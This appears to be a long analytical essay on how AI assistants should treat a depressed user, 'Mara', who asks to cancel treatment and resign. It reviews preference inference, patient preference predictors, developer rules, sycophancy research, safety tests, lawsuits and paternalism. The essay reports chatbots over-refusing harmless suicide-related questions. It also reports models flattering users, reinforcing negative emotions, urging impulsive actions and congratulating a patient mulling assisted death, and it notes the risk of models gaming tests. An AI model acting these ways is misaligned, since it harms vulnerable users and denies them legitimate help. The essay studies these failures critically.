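- Inner coherence, $\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$. The assistant must not cause too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as her momentary wants and her long-term values. ($D_{\text{coh}}$ measures the conflict, and $\gamma$ lets distant conflict count for less.)
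- Reflective endorsement, $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$. Looking back from the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with the course of events $\tau$.
- Bounded influence, $\sum_t \Delta_\theta(t) \le B$ and $\Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$. Her preferences must not move too far, or too fast, from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity, $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$. The assistant must not be expected to increase the factual error in beliefs that shape her preferences.
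- Empowerment under uncertainty. The less sure the assistant is about what she wants, the more it should protect her future options.

Coherence and reflective endorsement help less than one would hope in Mara's case. Despair can be perfectly coherent, because a person may feel at every level that nothing is worth doing. Reflective endorsement doesn't separate the options, because Mara ends up approving of whichever one the assistant chooses. If it cancels her appointments, she approves while in despair, and if it keeps them, she approves after recovering.

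Bounded influence may even count against helping her. If we score despair as 0 and recovery as 1, then compared with doing nothing, cancelling moves her preferences by 0 and keeping the appointments moves them by 1 in a single month. Any limit below 1 per month on how fast a policy may change her preferences would rule out her recovery, as constrained real-time reward did.

Kanwal and Tran admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's preferences already reflect harm, as in addiction, and the same reasoning seems to cover depression. They also allow the baseline to vary with the setting, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. For Mara, the comparison could be with a good human carer, but it would then depend mostly on an idea of what good carers do, which is close to the role standards of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

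The remaining two limits are more useful. Protecting her options counts against dropping every visit at once, and even more strongly against sending the resignation. Her request rests on the belief that nothing will help, and if that belief is false, epistemic integrity does not allow the assistant to agree with it. Cancelling the physiotherapy might also break this limit, because she would no longer see any evidence against the belief.

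Separating beliefs from preferences can sometimes remove the ambiguity. Suppose Mara's −3 for keeping the appointments consists of −5 for the effort and +2 for the benefit she expects. If better information raised the expected benefit to +8, her score for keeping them would rise to +3, above her +2 for cancelling, without any change in her values. She would then rank keeping them first both in despair and after recovery, so her assistant would no longer have to choose between her preferences in the two states.

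That depends on whether she can take the information in, which severe depression may prevent, and on whether her forecast is wrong. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited, and after Mara's three years of pain, even her physiotherapist may not know how much she would gain from more treatment.

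## Can a system tell a distorted preference from a real change of mind?

Separating Mara's beliefs from her preferences only helps if her assistant can find out which changed. Suppose its only evidence is that she now cancels most of her physiotherapy. She may value rest more than she used to, or she may value recovery as much as ever but underestimate her chances.

The earlier model of her refusals, in which going to physiotherapy is worth $pB/(1+kD) - C$ to her, can represent both cases. Here $p$ is the chance of benefit as she sees it, and $C$ now includes lost rest as well as effort. The benefit, delay and discount rate keep their earlier values in both cases ($B = 10$, $D = 6$ and $k = 0.1$).

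| | Values rest | Underrates her chances |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of benefit as she sees it | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cost of going | 3.875 | 2 |
| Value of going | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Appointments she attends | 32% | 32% |

(The last row uses the standard formula for noisy choices, with $\beta = 1$.) Her assistant could watch her for ten years without learning which column describes her. Yet in the first case she would probably want it to stop sending reminders, and in the second she might be grateful for better information.

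### Why behaviour isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $f$, which turns what she wants into what she does. The planner contains all her good sense, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only her behaviour, $\pi = f(R)$, and has to infer $R$ from it.

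Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner ignores the reward function $R$ and always produces the behaviour $\pi$. Even knowing exactly what Mara would do in every situation would therefore not be enough, on its own, to work out what she wants.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd ones are among the simplest:

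- Mara wants nothing, and would behave the same way whatever she wanted.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has an opposite that is about as simple. If Mara's behaviour fits someone who wants to recover and pursues recovery imperfectly, it fits equally well someone who wants to stay ill but plans as if she wanted to recover.

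Some of the argument is less certain than the theorem. The simplicity results assume a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture. People also interpret one another every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is possible because people share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. Such assumptions rule out the interpretation that Mara wants to stay ill, but they help much less in choosing between the columns of the table, because wanting rest and losing hope are both ordinary.

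### Telling the system which mistakes to expect

A system can better identify what someone wants if its designers specify the mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that went only by his behaviour would infer that he values smoking. The paper describes a program that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

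They tested it on simulated people choosing where to have lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program considers many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

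Here $\theta$ is a complete description of a possible person, $a$ is her behavior as the program recorded it, and $P(\theta)$ is the probability the designers assigned beforehand to such a person.

In one test, the simulated person ate at the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe, whereas a version that made no allowance for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 volunteers who saw the same choices, 54% (±7 points) picked the cafe. The program's estimate was close to the volunteers' judgment, but they were almost evenly split, so the match is weak evidence that the program was right. Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard than human opinion.

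The program favoured the cafe partly because its designers had classed the pull of the doughnuts as a bias. Someone who thinks it reasonable to live for the moment could class it as a preference, and would then interpret the same three lunches differently. In Mara's case, the designers must similarly decide whether to include "underrates her chances" among the possible errors. If they leave it out, the system has to treat her hopelessness as something she wants.

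If they include it, they also have to choose its starting probability. In the example above, attendance data can't correct that choice, because both explanations predict that she attends 32% of her appointments. A system that starts 70% confident that she underrates her chances will still be 70% confident after a hundred more appointments. Clinical studies could provide a better starting figure. For example, 26% of the depressed inpatients whom Ganzini and colleagues followed clearly wanted more treatment once they had recovered. But using 26% as an error rate assumes that these patients were right after they recovered and wrong while they were depressed.

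Later researchers have tried to learn people's biases instead of listing them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one attempt that starts by assuming people are nearly rational and then adjusts to fit someone who isn't. This seems promising for ordinary mistakes, but less so for severe depression, where a person's choices may be far from rational.

Progress in theory has been clearer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much uncertainty about the reward function remains under each of the most common models of behaviour, and how far a person can depart from a model before the model gives wrong answers. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis of uncertainty to people who discount hyperbolically. Designers can use these results to see what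 an assumption about Mara's behaviour would let them infer, but not to decide whether the assumption is true.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that behaviour alone still can't identify both preferences and beliefs. Inferring one is easier when the other is known. A player serving wants to win the game, so her choices can reveal what she believes about her chances. If Mara's assistant knew how much she wanted to recover and how much of a burden each trip was, it could work out how low she rates her chances of recovery.

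### People who change their answers

A system that collects choices over time can at least detect when they change. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people changed 6–20% of their answers to repeated cases, which suggests that detecting a change is less informative than one might hope. The analysis included only 404 people, about a third of those who passed the attention checks, because the rest completed too few sessions.

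The researchers measured whether each participant gave the same answer when a case came up again. They also fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and checked whether that participant's models agreed. They then split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
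| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more on the facts that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but they started out weighing more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They went on weighing many facts, with little overall change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They changed how much weight they gave to different facts |

Tiredness or reflection could explain the first two patterns. The last pattern is just as ambiguous, because someone whose priorities keep shifting may be careless or may be judging each case on its merits.

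Instability also made people harder to predict. For models trained on each person's own choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. For a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. In the least stable group, errors also increased with time since training in three of four tests. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because no model can be right both times when someone gives opposite answers to the same question.

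However, a preference's stability does not show whether it is distorted. If Mara's depression led her to give the same hopeless answer every day, a model could predict that answer very accurately and still give no indication of whether it came from the illness.

### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Doctors can use a prediction of what a patient would choose, even without an explanation. When a patient can't decide, many legal systems ask a surrogate, usually a relative, to choose as she would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard, called substituted judgement, into a factual question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that relatives' accuracy on the factual question rarely exceeds 68%.

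In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey a large population and use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that statistics about similar people don't respect her as an individual. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a personalised version, the P4, which would work roughly as follows:

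1. With the patient's permission, or her surrogate's, developers collect text by or about her. This could include emails, social media posts, health records and her answers to questions about treatment.
2. They fine-tune a language model on this text, which means training an existing model further so that its answers reflect hers. They can give medical material more influence by repeating it more often during training, and they leave out anything she has excluded.
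3. If she loses capacity, her doctors and family ask the model which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want them to decide.
4. They treat the answer as one piece of evidence, and remain responsible for the decision.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, that they have not yet completed a detailed prototype of this design. Related systems give some idea of how well it might work. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the P4, helped build one that predicted whether people would want resuscitation more accurately than their partners did (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on artificial patients based on the choices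 of real people with a history of cancer. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI proxy based on GPT-4o, which made recommendations about resuscitation in five imagined situations.

| Study | Tested on | Match with the person's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | 1,811 people in Switzerland | Up to 70.6% |
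| Cheng and colleagues | 50 artificial patients, 20 choices each | 70.5% |
| Sim and colleagues | 15 people, 75 decisions | 74.7% |

These systems seem to be about as accurate as relatives, or slightly better. Newer language models might improve on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but more data about the patient may help only up to a point. In Cheng and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

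Sim and colleagues report a higher figure, 86.7%, which the National University of Singapore also quotes on its project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. This is how often participants agreed with the proxy after reading its recommendation and reasons. They had already made their own choices, and the proxy had contradicted 19 of those choices. In nine of these cases, the participant changed their mind and agreed with the proxy.

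In the nine cases, the proxy may have reminded people of something they cared about, or they may have given in to a fluent argument. Either way, agreement after the fact is a poor measure of predictive accuracy. The record shows that people changed their minds but not whether they had good reason to, which is the problem this section began with.

### When the training text comes from an illness

None of these tests measured whether a predictor can detect the effects of depression. If Mara lost capacity after four months of depression, a P4 trained on her recent messages might accurately predict that she would refuse treatment because she believes nothing will help. The prediction would reflect her illness, but her family might mistake it for her settled view.

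Her messages could easily over-represent the illness. Suppose she used to send her assistant 100 messages a month about her health, and now sends 400 because she can't sleep. After 32 months of pain without depression and four months with it, a third of the messages would come from the depressed months. If developers used recent messages twice as often in training to keep the model up to date, half would.

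Earp and colleagues want to predict choices that fit a patient's deeper values, as she held them when she was last autonomous, rather than those driven by "temporary emotional states". In their reply, they also list as an advantage that a P4 could include information from the past few weeks or months, when relatives may not have been in touch. These aims conflict for a patient who has recently become depressed. The phrase "when last autonomous" doesn't resolve the conflict, because most depressed people keep the capacity to make their own decisions. Much of what Mara wrote while depressed would therefore count as the words of an autonomous person.

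Developers could leave out the depressed months or give them less influence. They would then have to decide when the depression began, and they might discard things she had learned in the meantime. If they went back to before the pain began, they would lose everything she wrote about recovering from her first operation, and that recovery is her best reason for refusing another. If someone has been depressed since childhood, almost nothing might be left to train on.

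The problem begins with choosing what to predict. A team that set out to build a predictor for resuscitation wrote on a BMJ blog that it had to choose between the decision on a patient's record and the one the patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues say that if a morbid fear of needles once stopped a patient from consenting to injections, a P4 should not reject injections for that reason. That seems right, but it is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, because her behaviour alone can't show that the fear is not one of her values.

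*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a P4 is unnecessary when there is good evidence of what the patient wanted, and unhelpful when there isn't. This may overlook cases where the evidence is scattered across thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. But the objection suggests a better use for the technology, which is finding that evidence. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 citing an email from 1990 in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. The email is more useful than the prediction because his family can see when he wrote it and ask what was happening in his life then. Mara's family could do the same with dated quotations from before and during her depression.

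### Evidence that could separate the explanations

What Mara said when she was well is most useful if it was about the illness. Her instruction to continue physiotherapy shows that she valued it then, but not that she still does. If she had said "when I'm low I always think treatment is pointless, and I'm usually wrong", she would have supplied the missing assumption herself, and her assistant would not have to rely on its designers' idea of her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such self-assessments can change with circumstances, so ideally she would have said it more than once.

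A stable preference is more informative if her assistant asks her when she is in different moods, not just on different days. Hopelessness is a less likely explanation if she wants to stop physiotherapy even on her better afternoons, and a more likely one if she wants to stop only on her worst nights. This comparison isn't possible for someone whose mood never lifts.

New information could directly distinguish between the explanations in the table's two columns. Some clinical tests of capacity similarly assess whether evidence could change a patient's mind. Suppose her physiotherapist convinces her, on good grounds, that her chance of benefit is 0.5. If she simply values rest, she already believed this and will go on attending 32% of her appointments. If she had been underrating her chances, her attendance should rise to about 75%. She would then be about 13 times as likely to attend all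 of the next three appointments if she had been underrating her chances as she would be if she simply values rest.

If she keeps cancelling, her assistant learns less, because she may have heard the figure without being able to believe it. It should therefore ask her what she thinks her chances are. Keswani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own data, and want future studies to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. An answer of "about even" would suggest that she is cancelling because she wants rest, while "one in five" would suggest hopelessness, though she may be in no state to give a considered answer.

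## How do today's AI assistants respond to users in pain or despair?

Whether an assistant asks Mara about her chances or cancels her appointments depends largely on how its developer trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, publish documents describing how their models should behave. An assistant following either one would probably question her request to cancel everything and resign (C), but leave most of the final decision to her. Tests suggest that models respond well when a single message shows clear danger, but less reliably over a long conversation.

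### What the developers' rules would mean for Mara

OpenAI rewrote its rulebook, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. In the passage most relevant to Mara, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model risks "paternalism or worse" if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI says the model should instead consider how that person might respond to relevant information or more time to think.

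OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can treat her idealised preference as a reason to point this out or ask her a question, but it should leave the decision to her, even if it predicts that she will change her mind.

The angry email is close to Mara's resignation letter, but anger often fades overnight, so asking again in the morning is a good safeguard. Mara, however, has been depressed for four months and may well give the same answer in the morning. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases, which seems a fair criticism of the email example.

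Under the new Spec, past conversations and stored memories should also inform the model's understanding of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that the model should not overgeneralise from them or let them override the details of a request. Mara's earlier instruction would therefore be a good reason to ask about her friends' visits, but not to keep the visits once she has confirmed that she wants them cancelled.

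In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, its current rules for Claude. Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' decisions about matters "within their own life and purview" and to give weight to their "long-term flourishing". If a lawful activity would endanger only the user, Claude should generally err on the side of the user's autonomy. Anthropic uses reflective endorsement mainly to judge dependence on Claude, which is acceptable if the user "would endorse" it "on reflection".

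Both sets of rules lead to the same response to Mara's refusal of a second operation (B). The decision is hers, it is lawful, and she has a good reason for it. An assistant might ask whether she wants to put any questions to the surgeon first, but it should then write to the hospital.

Her third request is harder under both companies' rules. Claude has more room to decline, because Anthropic lets it refuse to take part in something it objects to, as long as it is open about refusing. It could tell Mara that it won't send the resignation tonight, and she could send it herself. OpenAI's rules point more towards warning her and then complying. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an earlier explanation from OpenAI, says the company wants models to follow a chain of command "even when some people might disagree with the result", because it values human autonomy. Neither company would want its model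 to secretly keep the visits while telling Mara it had cancelled them, since both require honesty.

The visits also matter because without them the assistant might become Mara's main company. When a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. OpenAI changed its principles in October 2025 so that models should encourage users to seek help from people they know and from professionals, according to *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* in Becker's Behavioral Health. An assistant following either rule should speak up for the visits more than for the job.

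Claude should refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business that built the app has told it to stick to other topics. Users can ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal problems, but only if they show no signs of risk. It is unclear whether saying "nothing will help" is such a sign. Hopelessness often accompanies a wish to die, but many people in pain who say this are talking only about their treatment.

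These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude.

### How many users show signs of distress?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations that suggested heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the numbers at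 about 1.2 million people for possible suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 for possible psychosis or mania.

OpenAI produced these figures by defining each kind of conversation and estimating how many users had one. It cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The first figure counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it would leave out someone like Mara, who is hopeless but has said nothing about dying.

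Because these users are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, with made-up error rates, that a detector catches 90% of users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, 150 show the signs, and the detector catches 135 of them. It also flags about 1,000 others, so only 12% of its flags are correct. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a gentle question or a helpline number, but it would be a bad basis for taking away anyone's control over their own calendar.

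Anthropic's June 2025 study, *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*, found that about 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, advice about personal matters or companionship. The study used software that summarises conversations without a person reading them. Its figure can't be compared with OpenAI's figures, because it is a share of conversations rather than users, and it includes people who ask for relationship advice, most of whom are not in danger.

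### Agreeing with a hopeless user

Training on human feedback can teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after users noticed how much it flattered them. The company said the update had also pleased people by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

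An assistant with this fault would be particularly bad for Mara, because it would agree with her that nothing will help and praise her resignation letter.

The problem extended beyond one update. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models in 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better. Anthropic's study of emotional conversations found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of conversations where users sought support or advice. That rate could be proper if most users were being reasonable, but it means a user with a mistaken belief can't count on being told.

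In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for more serious effects in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. An automated classifier flagged a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300, and of distorting their value judgements in roughly one in 2,100. Users tended to rate conversations with this kind of risk more favourably than others, so a developer who relied on ratings would reward some of the conversations it should be trying to prevent. However, the classifier measured the potential for distortion, and could seldom show that anyone had changed their mind or acted on what Claude wrote.

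Developers are still trying to reduce flattery. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI notice from 29 October 2026 about an update to make GPT-6 less flattering in ChatGPT. The update applied to people on the free and cheapest plans and didn't change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans.

### Tests of how models answer people at risk

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a revised version of GPT-5, which it released in October 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that, in the company's automated tests, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

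Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o, reviewing over 1,800 answers. They found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. OpenAI reported that the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, as experts often disagree about the right answer to a distressed person.

The improvement is probably real, since both the automated scores and the clinicians' judgements show it. Its size is less certain because OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and chose the test questions, which were deliberately difficult. A model can also learn to produce the kind of answer that scores well on a test. These results concern a model from 2025, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2.

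Chatbots also fail users when they refuse too much. In a study published in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question could be. ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that the clinicians considered most dangerous. Gemini often declined even harmless questions, such as requests for statistics. A chatbot that did this would be little help to a bereaved parent or a nurse.

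Anthropic reported far less over-refusal in its December 2025 post *Protecting the Well-Being of Our Users*. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm. But a reply can be unhelpful without being a refusal. If Mara asked for help declining surgery and received a list of helplines, she might reasonably conclude that the assistant had stopped listening once she mentioned depression. None of these tests covers people who are ill, able to decide, and asking for help with a lawful choice that others might question, so they give little idea of how a model would handle her second request.

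### Long conversations and memory

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as conversations grew longer. A model might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, then give an answer that broke its own rules many messages later. In October, OpenAI estimated that the revised GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long conversations the company had selected as likely to cause failures. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) also reports that OpenAI still considered some of the new model's answers undesirable, and that users could choose older, less safe models.

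Anthropic's December 2025 tests show the effect of conversation length more clearly. In the first test below, the model answered a single message that showed clear risk. In the second, it held a conversation over several turns. In the third, it took over real conversations that had begun with an older version of Claude and that users had submitted as feedback.

| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
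|---|---|---|---|
| Single message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation over several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over an older conversation | 36% | 73% | 70% |

A developer who tested only single messages would have seen almost no difference between these models. The longer tests also used harder material, so length may not explain the whole drop. The third is still the most relevant to Mara, whose assistant has received four months of despairing messages. Once a model has settled into agreeing with a user, it has to contradict its own earlier answers to disagree.

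Some safeguards depend on a sudden change in the user. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan to send conversations that show "signs of acute distress" to slower models that reason before answering. This could help in an emergency, but a user who becomes slightly more hopeless each week may never trigger the switch.

Memory can carry sycophancy into a new conversation. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2025) tested this using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models tended to agree more when they had information about the user, and summaries like those assistants store as memories had the largest effect. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement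 rose by 45%. The study was small and did not select participants for being unwell.

An assistant might store the note "finds visits exhausting, prefers to be alone," which treats how Mara felt during four bad months as part of her character. If the note included the date and mentioned that she was depressed at the time, the assistant would have a reason to ask her again. Her instruction from before the depression needs a date for the same reason.

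### Lawsuits and new laws

Families have begun to sue over deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. In the best-known case against OpenAI, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old sued in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life, according to a summary by the Australian Psychological Society. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that he had broken ChatGPT's rules and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both sides are right about what the chatbot wrote, it gave harmful answers despite repeatedly referring him to help. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, several of them about adults.

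An earlier case concerned Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued it and Google in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, and declined to rule at that stage that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury in those cases will decide what a chatbot's developer owes a user in despair.

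Some American states have passed laws of their own:

- New York has required companion chatbots since November 2025 to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users regularly that they are not human.
- California has had similar rules since January 2026, with extra protections for children. People harmed by a violation can sue.
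- Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy in August 2025, although licensed therapists may still use it for administrative and some supporting tasks.

These laws would do little for Mara. The New York and California rules apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and she has not. California also exempts chatbots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Mara's assistant manages her calendar but also talks to her at night, so a court might have to decide whether it is a companion. Even if it is, the California law doesn't address whether an assistant should send a depressed user's resignation. Such a rule would be hard to write well, because making companies liable whenever users regret a request would encourage them to refuse requests from anyone who mentioned being ill.

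### Congratulating a dying patient

In September 2026 Andrew Hastie, an Australian MP, told a parliamentary inquiry about a terminally ill constituent who had told a chatbot they were considering voluntary assisted dying. According to The Queenslander's *‘Congratulations!’ AI tells user mulling assisted death* (2026), the chatbot's replies included "Congratulations!" and "that is wonderful news!". Hastie said the replies showed how far the chatbot fell short of ordinary ethical standards.

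Hastie's account is second-hand, based on an email he received in July, and the report doesn't name the chatbot or give the rest of the exchange. The cheerful phrases look more like a stock response to someone announcing a plan than a considered view about assisted dying. If so, a more agreeable model would not have done any better, because the chatbot apparently failed to distinguish this plan from an ordinary one.

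Refusing to discuss the subject would also have been a poor answer. Assisted dying is legal in Western Australia for people who meet strict conditions, and this person was only considering it. Treating them as a suicidal user in an emergency would have ignored the difference between a dying patient considering a lawful option and someone in a sudden crisis. A good reply might have acknowledged how serious the decision was and asked what had led them to think about it. The answer could reveal untreated pain, fear of being a burden or a settled view, and each calls for a different conversation.

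### Should software assess capacity?

Philip Nitschke is an Australian former doctor who campaigns for assisted dying. In 2021 he told the Swiss news service SWI swissinfo.ch that he hoped to remove psychiatric review from the assisted dying process and develop an AI system to screen people for mental capacity. He acknowledged widespread scepticism, particularly from psychiatrists.

His criticism of the present system has some merit. Doctors often explained their capacity assessments poorly in the Dutch psychiatric cases. Software could present the same questions to everyone and keep a complete record of the answers.

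Sceptics of automated capacity tests have the stronger case. A developer who automated the MacCAT-T interview would have to invent a pass mark, and the software might miss the same impairments in severe depression that the interview seems to miss. People could also practise for an automated test or retake it until they passed. And a capacity test can't establish that a request is voluntary, since the program may have no information about who else is in the room or what they said beforehand.

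Errors would also be much more serious than a chatbot's errors about whether to show a helpline number. If 200 people who lacked the capacity to decide took the test and the software correctly identified 90% of them, it would still pass the other 20, and for some of them nobody would find out in time. The software would be much safer as an aid to a doctor, who could read the full interview, ask about answers that seemed rehearsed or hopeless, and see the person again a few weeks later.

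## How far should an assistant defer when it cannot tell?

An AI assistant that can't assess Mara's capacity must still decide whether to send her resignation letter at once, refuse, or look for an option in between. Philosophers who discuss paternalism, meaning interference with people against their will and for their own good, have mostly had laws and doctors in mind, but one of their distinctions fits the assistant's problem well.

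### Soft and hard paternalism

A hard paternalist thinks it can be right to stop competent adults from harming themselves even when their choice is fully voluntary. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice isn't voluntary enough, or to find out whether it is. *A Restriction Maybe, but is it Paternalism?* (2007) quotes Joel Feinberg's definition of soft paternalism, which lets the state step in when "temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is voluntary or not".

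In Mill's example of the unsafe bridge, a soft paternalist may hold the man back long enough to learn whether he knows about the danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, if he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him go, while a hard paternalist might still stop him.

Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, lists factors that can make a choice less voluntary, including coercion, factual mistakes, bad reasoning, haste and emotional states unsuited to clear thinking. Feinberg asked only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and required more voluntariness for larger and less reversible harms, much like the sliding scale for capacity. Mara's letter gives reason to suspect at least two of these factors. "Nothing will help" may be a factual mistake, and she has been depressed for four months.

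For Feinberg, however, predicted regret alone does not justify interfering with a choice. Arneson gives the example of young adults who choose to smoke, knowing that older smokers often wish they had never started. Their choice can still be voluntary, and Feinberg gives the present self authority over the later one. Mara's assistant therefore can't hold back her letter unless it has a reason to doubt the choice she is making now, beyond the fact that she will probably regret it.

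A question or a warning doesn't restrict Mara. A short delay is the mildest response that does, because it removes no option and she gets what she asked for if her choice turns out to be voluntary. Feinberg (1977) defended a right to die in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, but he accepted this kind of check. He thought others must not obstruct a choice to die except to determine whether it is "genuinely voluntary".

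Arneson defends some hard paternalism. He thinks an absolute rule against interfering is fanaticism when interference would do someone enormous good and barely restrict her. This is persuasive for a friend who knows Mara well, but much less so for an assistant that isn't even sure what she wants, because it would need to be confident about what is good for her. Someone would also have to define her good, and Laukkonen and colleagues leave open whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should do so.

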